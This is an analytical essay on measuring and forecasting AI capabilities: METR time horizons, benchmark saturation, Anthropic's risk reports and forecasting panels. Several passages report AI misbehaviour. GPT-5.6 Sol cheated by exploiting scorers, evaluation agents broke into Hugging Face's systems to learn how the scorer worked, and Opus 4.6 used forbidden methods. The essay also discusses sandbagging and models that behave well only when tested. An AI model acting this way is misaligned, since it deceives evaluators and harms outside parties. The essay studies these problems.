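METR estimated Mythos's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper limit is higher for Opus 4.6 even though it is the weaker model, which suggests that the suite does little to constrain either estimate from above. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed a 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours.

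METR said its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. But forecasters also need to know how much more capable the model is, because the slope of a trend line depends on the distance between points.

### Three horizons for one model

METR normally gives a model six attempts at each task, roughly a thousand runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Several people then review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. If a model rarely cheats, how the reviewers count those runs hardly affects its results.

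METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR discarded the cheating runs, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. An invented example shows how the gap becomes so large. A model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It completes five honestly, fails one and cheats on four. The slope is again 1.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate | Implied horizon |
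|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5 of 10 | 8 hours |
| Discard | 5 of 6 | 40 hours |
| Count as successes | 9 of 10 | 72 hours |

The estimates in the lower two rows depend heavily on one honest failure. If the model had passed that attempt too, neither row would have an upper limit.

METR did not call any of its three figures robust, and each has a clear weakness. The 11.3-hour estimate is within the range of the suite, but METR calculated it by counting every task on which Sol cheated as a failure. Sol may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, and cheated because it was easier. If the reviewers caught all the cheating, the figure is best read as a conservative estimate of Sol's ability.

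Discarding the cheating runs avoids that assumption but requires assuming that Sol was no more likely to cheat on tasks it would have failed than on tasks it would have solved. If a model cheats when it gets stuck, discarding those runs removes mostly failures, so its horizon is overestimated. Counting the runs as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. It also gives a horizon about nine times the length of the hardest tasks in the suite, which Lee says take people about 30 hours.

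The scoring rule also determines how fast progress appears to be, even when the runs are the same. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, so if GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, there was no progress by June. If it was 71 hours, the best horizon doubled every seven or eight weeks, and if it was 270 hours, about once a month.

METR's policy is to publish a horizon on its chart once it has an estimate it considers reliable. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took values from the chart's data file on 6 October, the last logged update was the one that added Mythos. Anyone extending the published line that autumn therefore had no data on models released in the previous five months.

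### Would a stricter standard remove the ceiling?

Gary Marcus objects that the ceiling exists only because METR requires so little reliability. If a model has to succeed nearly every time, its horizon is much shorter, and the existing tasks are long enough to measure it. He had already criticised the scale in 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he praised METR's tasks but found it odd to measure their difficulty in human working time and then judge models by the tasks they get right half the time.

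Naam has a point at 80% reliability. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart, and the suite has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours. But 4 hours is only two doublings short of 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several estimates suggest, successors to a model tested in March 2026 would reach 16 hours by about November, so the stricter standard would postpone the problem by eight months.

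A 99% horizon would be much further below the suite's ceiling. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, which would need more than two years of doublings to reach the limit. The problem would then be the suite's short tasks, where one broken task in a hundred could account for the whole 1% failure rate.

The reliability standard matters more on real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimated success rates for coding agents on its own researchers' tasks. The last two rows below come from a rough calculation that draws a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its range.

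| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending each curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the last figure would be 24 minutes. But Naam also finds that the 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October, using a longer version of OpenAI's data. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts the October horizon at 16 minutes, and he gives about nine minutes for similar data from Google.

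Naam concludes that benchmark charts badly misrepresent what AI can do in practice. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- or fourfold, or a year of progress or less at the benchmark's pace. However, he is comparing measured success with an extrapolation, not with a horizon METR observed.

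Averages over real work also hide large differences between jobs. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Marcus's standard is the sensible one for a company deciding what to delegate, though it is too strict for judging misuse.

### The update of November 2026

METR saw the need for longer tests before models reached the limit of what its task suite could measure. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build more tasks as capabilities advanced. On 20 November it published new evaluations of public models, chosen for their relevance to AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities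 are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review.

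In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

If AI can write much of the code for the next model but can't think of a useful way to test it, as the evaluation-design result suggests, AI assistance will speed up development more than evaluation. One task is weak evidence for this general claim, though, and models may help a good deal with building tests that people have designed. The task is also too hard for current models, whereas the old suite was too easy. Because every model fails it, it can't separate the models or show how close any of them is to success, though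 the first useful design would be easy to notice.

Kinniment and colleagues pair the time horizon with an index, MCI. An index can place models on a common scale without converting their ability into human hours, which is useful when nobody has timed people on the longest tasks. In an online discussion that spring, one commenter had predicted such a change. The commenter thought METR might be able to tell whether AI made people ten times as productive, but not whether its time horizon exceeded 200 hours. The drawback of an index is that a point on MCI, like a point on Epoch's index, has no obvious meaning outside the scale.

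The update includes an appendix of diagnostics for time horizons. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended that readers interpret horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly as benchmarks added longer tasks. Their plots had shown that a task ten times longer is sometimes hardly any harder for AI, so adding longer tasks to a suite doesn't guarantee that it will cover a wider range of difficulty.

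An independent reanalysis nine days after the update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested another weak point, the time each task takes a human. METR treats these times as exactly known, although a time may come from a few successful attempts or from a guess. The reanalysis included this uncertainty in its estimates of the models' horizons and the doubling time, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because METR's averages leave out those who would have needed longer.

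A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that factor equals nearly five months of progress. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same.

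The slope would change if the error depended on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short by ordinary professional standards, and the horizons of the newest models have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's simulations in the spring indicated that noise in the estimated times of long tasks has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the longer tasks added in November make both more important.

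### How long tests last, and how long they take to build

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the 228-task suite on 29 January and reported that the extra tasks gave tighter estimates, especially at the upper end. The warning about 16 hours came 99 days later. The November update came about nine months after METR's February report. At a four-month doubling time, the best horizon grows almost fivefold in nine months, so a suite designed for February's models would be far too short by November.

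FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted longer. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

For most of that time, though, the test contained mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the corrected version separated the leading models for about twelve weeks. Checking a test after publication uses up some of its useful life, though checking it earlier delays the launch.

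ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training, may have become too easy for the best models in less than six months. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI describes the test as saturated. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that score using OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working context. With the standard software it uses to compare developers, the foundation measured 62.7%. The test can still measure improvement with the standard software, but the higher score better reflects what the model can do with good tools.

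These are prominent tests that models saturated quickly, and they are a poor guide to the average benchmark. More than half of the recent benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined had not reached high saturation. But developers of safety evaluations, like the makers of these prominent tests, need tasks that the best models can't yet do.

MirrorCode, a benchmark built by METR and Epoch AI, shows how such an effort can fail. In each task, a model has to reimplement an existing program. A METR employee wrote that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark while it was still in development. In April 2026, Epoch reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. The same model had a 12-hour time horizon on METR's suite.

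The two results are compatible if rebuilding a program is a long task but unusually well suited to AI. The existing program is an exact specification, and the model can check its output against the original's throughout. The METR employee also called MirrorCode's tasks less representative of those already in the suite. Builders can make tasks longer fairly easily by choosing this kind of work, but a model's success on them is weaker evidence of how it would do on other long tasks.

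Timing people is also expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that many experienced programmers would accept several weeks of work, since they might have to leave their jobs. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. Those hours would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, so the larger figure assumes specialists paid more than $300 an hour.

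Either sum is small for a leading AI company, and fifty people can work in parallel. The length of each task is harder to get around. A 160-hour task takes one person four working weeks, however much money METR has. A task of about 700 hours takes four months, by which time the best model's horizon would have doubled. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, models would reach that length in a little under two years. After that, timing a person from start to finish would take longer than the models' horizon takes to double. To avoid that delay, evaluators would have to estimate the times, split the tasks up or use a measure that doesn't depend on human hours.

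### Models that recognise a test

Longer tasks don't help if a model behaves differently because it is being tested, and agents can pay close attention to the test itself. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

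The incident is strong evidence that agents can act on the knowledge that they are being scored, but weak evidence that they can recognise a disguised test, because a hacking exercise is easy to identify as a test. It does not show a model concealing an ability. Neither does GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, since a model that exploits a scorer is trying to get a higher score.

A model that knows it is being tested can bias estimates of its abilities in either direction. If it performs worse on purpose, evaluators underestimate its abilities and expect dangerous ones too late, whereas undetected cheating leads them to overestimate its abilities and expect dangerous ones too early. In tests of a model's tendencies, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

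A growing bias distorts forecasts more than a constant one, which would shift the trend line without changing its slope. Suppose the true horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, reaching 128 hours after a year. If by then deliberate underperformance halves the newest model's measured horizon, evaluators would measure 64 hours and calculate a doubling time of six months. They would forecast a 1,000-hour horizon in another two years, when it is really one year away. If undetected cheating had instead doubled the measured horizon, they would measure 256 hours and expect 1,000 hours in six months.

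Evaluators have a better chance of catching cheating than deliberate failure, because cheating leaves traces in the record of a run, and METR's reviewers look for them. A model that fails on purpose may leave only a wrong answer, which looks like any other failure.

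## Anthropic's risk reports: deciding when tests can no longer rule danger out

When METR's tasks become too easy for a model, METR can still publish a minimum for the model's time horizon. A developer that has promised extra safeguards above a certain level of ability needs a maximum, because it has to show that the model is still below that level. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could do AI research had become too easy to set a maximum. Anthropic based its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the level mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

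### Tests that count only when a model fails

Any model with a given dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test for it. A model that fails therefore probably lacks the ability, provided that the testers elicited its best performance and it didn't fail on purpose. Passing doesn't show that a model has the ability, because the test covers only part of what the ability requires.

Suppose a model that could replace a junior researcher has a 95% chance of passing a coding test, and a model that couldn't has a 20% chance. Someone who gives a new model a one-in-five chance of being able to do the job should lower that to 1.5% if the model fails the test. Once models that couldn't do the job also pass 95% of the time, the test is saturated, and the estimate stays at one in five whether the new model passes or fails.

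A developer in this position can build a harder test, change the pass mark, rely on people's judgement, or apply the safeguards without deciding whether the model needs them. Anthropic changed the pass mark in a biology trial in which experts use a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders count how many of 18 possible critical errors the protocol contains. Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning, but after consulting experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers closer to what real laboratory work would require.

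The group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, which is close to the old mark and far from the new one. The new mark may well be more realistic, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for it. The trial also can't show which model helped most, because the groups with more time made fewer errors. Participants averaged 8.4 errors with two days on Opus 4, 6.6 with three days on Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with four days on Opus 4.5.

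### What Opus 4.6 could already do

The policy that applied in early February had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that the model would have to work reliably over long periods, not just succeed at a junior researcher's short tasks.

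The table gives the model's results on Anthropic's tests of research skill. The last column gives Anthropic's estimate of how long a person would need to reach the pass mark.

| Test | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with an experimental set-up) | 1 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 | 8 hours |
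| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | – |
| Improving a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 | 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 65.83% | 40 hours |
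| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 | – |

Anthropic concluded that the tests were saturated or nearly so, and decided to stop using all but the last of them. It named forecasting as the only exception, although Opus 4.6 also missed the pass mark on the compiler's complex tests. The compiler result is arguably the most informative in the table, because its pass mark is the only one that represents a full week of work. The pass marks that Opus 4.6 reached represent a day or less of human work, where Anthropic gives a time. The results therefore show that the model could do many research tasks of up to a day, but they provide little evidence about longer work.

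The result on low-level code is a reason not to rely on the failures either. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with about eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with about 40. Opus 4.6 reached just under 200-fold with the usual scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and well over 300-fold with an experimental one. If changing the scaffold can raise a model's result from the equivalent of about a day of human work to more than a week, a failure with the usual scaffold is weaker evidence of the model's limits than it seems.

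Anthropic also did not fully control the tests. In two parts of an evaluation on low-level code, Opus 4.6 repeatedly used forbidden methods. Under time pressure, staff also used the model to debug the software evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant danger in this for Opus 4.6, but acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation.

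### Sixteen employees

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This survey deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure, although people who have used a model less are also less able to judge it.

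Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the latter two groups had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, for instance that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five people in those groups and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

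Checking odd answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only those that pointed to higher risk. If the question led five people to overstate the risk, it may have led some of the other eleven to understate it, but following up with only the five could only lower the count. Even if nobody in a random sample of 16 had said the model could do the job, as many as 17% of the staff might still believe it could, at the usual 95% confidence level.

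The same people estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 answered, excluding the 700% estimate would lower the mean to about 115%.

Records of how staff used Claude for coding gave better evidence. They contained a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold required full automation, so these failures were direct evidence that the model had not reached it. Staff also reported that the model struggled to revise its plans, lost track of large codebases and lacked taste in finding simple solutions.

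Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. It therefore prepared the report on sabotage risk that the threshold would have required. It already met the other requirement, a level of security. Preparing the report was its most useful response to the uncertainty, because less then depended on whether 16 people were right. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi argued that the company was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

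### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Later that month, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a threshold based on the speed of progress. AI crosses it by doubling the rate of progress, which compresses two years of progress into one. After readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in version 3.1 on 2 April and said the substance had not changed significantly. Five days later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company assessed itself against "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress".

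That phrase excludes one-time jumps and speedups in coding alone. "AI-attributable" is the hardest part to measure. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, but would have gained 13 with more chips and staff and no AI help. The pace has doubled, but AI has made it only about 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the 13, so it has to be estimated, either with a model of how research works or from the judgement of the people doing the research.

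Failed tasks are also much weaker evidence that a model is below this threshold than that it is below the old one. A model that can't do a junior researcher's whole job may still double the pace if it does enough of the job quickly.

Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a threshold is crossed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that at the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims it describes as "ambitious but achievable". At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, however, it commits to maintaining specific protections.

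### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again relied mainly on the staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR began reviewing that part of the report on 6 March, and Anthropic gave it unpublished material, including the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it.

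METR's strongest objection was that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so a unanimous result could have reflected almost any estimate below 50%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have nudged staff towards low answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed the wording as a minor issue, along with the small sample and the one-sided follow-ups, which it knew about only from summaries. That seems right, because even 160 answers to the same question would not have distinguished 1% from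 49%.

The count was also wrong. Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but left it out of an updated version, which it wrote assuming Anthropic would correct the report.

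METR's other main objections did not depend on the survey's flaws. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, but did not explicitly argue that it would come first. Anthropic also argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction, which alone could speed up progress enormously. METR was therefore unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

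METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluation results and because months of public use had produced no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. Most of this evidence emerged after Anthropic released the model, so it could only confirm the decision afterward. If a company used a model only internally, there would be no public use to provide such evidence.

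Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It did not, and it made no redactions. METR still wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

### Reported speed and measured speed

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because developers in its own 2025 trial had misjudged this. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

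They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI when they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, the median doubling they reported for Opus 4.6 was actually a gain of about a third. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error from other people using much better tools, but the trial shows that people can sincerely report a speedup when AI has slowed them down.

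The slowdown result is now out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, its estimates suggested a speed-up but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and some withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with. This biases the comparison, because the remaining tasks are the ones where AI matters least. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find a fair control group and more tempting to rely on surveys instead.

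Counting output avoids asking people for their impressions. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A METR researcher assumed that code had made up half of the work and that research output grows with the square root of the amount of code. On those assumptions, eight times the code means 2.8 times (√8) the output per researcher. But AI tends to write more lines for the same job, and people use it for programs they wouldn't have written by hand. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is 2.7-fold and the gain in output is 1.6-fold. The researcher concluded that the gain was probably above twofold, but others at METR disagreed.

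Surveys have the same problem with low-value work. Suppose someone completes tasks in a 40-hour week that would have taken 160 hours without AI. They can fairly report working four times as fast. But if 100 of those 160 hours would have gone to optional charts and extra tests, worth a tenth as much per hour as the rest, the week produced only as much value as 70 hours of normal work.

### If staff really were four times as productive

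The fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview can be consistent with the company's estimate that overall progress had less than doubled. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes half of the work four times as fast. That half now takes 12.5 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 62.5 hours and runs 1.6 times as fast. The general formula is

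overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. With p at one half, the project can never run more than twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their gain at about twelvefold. On half of the work, going from fourfold to twelvefold raises the overall speed only from 1.6 to 1.85.

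In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes the stronger reading, in which AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, meetings and thinking included. The remaining bottleneck is then computing power for experiments. He estimates that

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, quadrupling labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which labour doesn't speed up. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2.

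He is unsure of the exponent for labour, and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. His formula gives very different answers across that range:

| Exponent for labour | AI progress with fourfold labour | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7-fold |

At the top of the range, a true fourfold gain would already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which implies about 40-fold. That figure would be right in Greenblatt's formula only if the exponent were about 0.25, although he doesn't trust the formula for speed-ups above about 30-fold. He suggests that Anthropic either used its own model, which it should publish or have outsiders review, or regarded its survey answers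 as impressions that don't correspond to any exact quantity.

Greenblatt did not believe the fourfold figure. His rough guess was that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by his formula speeds up AI progress by 18%. The bottleneck example gives nearly the same result. If AI makes half of each person's work four times as fast, labour as a whole is 1.6 times as fast and AI progress is about 20% faster. A "fourfold" speedup can therefore mean a modest gain or one close to the threshold, depending on how the staff understood the question.

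If Greenblatt came to believe the strong reading, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of this change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. He therefore wanted Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent on it, and ideally to let an outside body run such surveys at several companies.

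He also wasn't reassured by Anthropic's point that any AI help in making the jump to Mythos came from earlier models. He argued that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

### The August report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

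In February, Anthropic could still point to ordinary tasks that its model failed. By August, its case depended on a speed-up being below a factor of 2, which is much harder to establish. An error of a third, smaller than the one the developers made in METR's trial, can turn a true factor of 2 into an estimate of 1.5 or less. The company also had a clear interest in the answer, though without a reliable measure even a disinterested estimate could have been on the wrong side of 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

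Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. He also reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

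## Forecasts that can be checked: expert panels, superforecasters and AI 2027

People who argued in November 2026 over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research had no agreed way to measure it. A forecast of a benchmark score on a stated date is easier to check, and several groups have now made enough of them to have a track record. Expert panels have mostly forecast lower scores than AI systems later reached. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, forecast faster progress than occurred.

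### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how accurately people predict, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

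Three of these questions were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
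|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain these numbers. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the overall result doesn't show the superforecasters' larger errors on AI.

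### What the panel expected of 2026

FRI now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test drawn from programming contests. When the test appeared in June 2025, leading models solved none of its hard problems without outside tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*.

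The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

According to a reader's comment on that post, the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems solved. The usual 95% interval for five out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 had added only two. This is a good reason not to call the result a fivefold gain in ability. But the panel was forecasting a single model's score, and its forecast of 14% equals about two problems, compared with the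 five that GPT-5.2 solved.

Later sets of problems may be harder or easier, though FRI says the question can't now resolve below 33%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

The panel's next checkable forecast was the longest 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected answers between 20 April and 11 May and gave 1.5 hours as the current record. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam's figure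 of 4 hours for the same model would put it above all three medians.

To go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. If it doubled every four months, it would pass six hours by then. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast six hours.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. They gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, its growth would then have to slow to about one doubling every three years to fit that forecast. Medians of separate questions may not reflect any one person's view, but a forecaster who expected the seven-month trend to continue would have said 2027.

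Both misses became visible before the end of 2026, which makes the panel look worse than a full set of results might. A year-end forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a model beats it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd's October tally has the same problem. He says his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 might turn out too high.

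### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest's survey avoids this bias because every question had the same deadline, the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results shown in the table.

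| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
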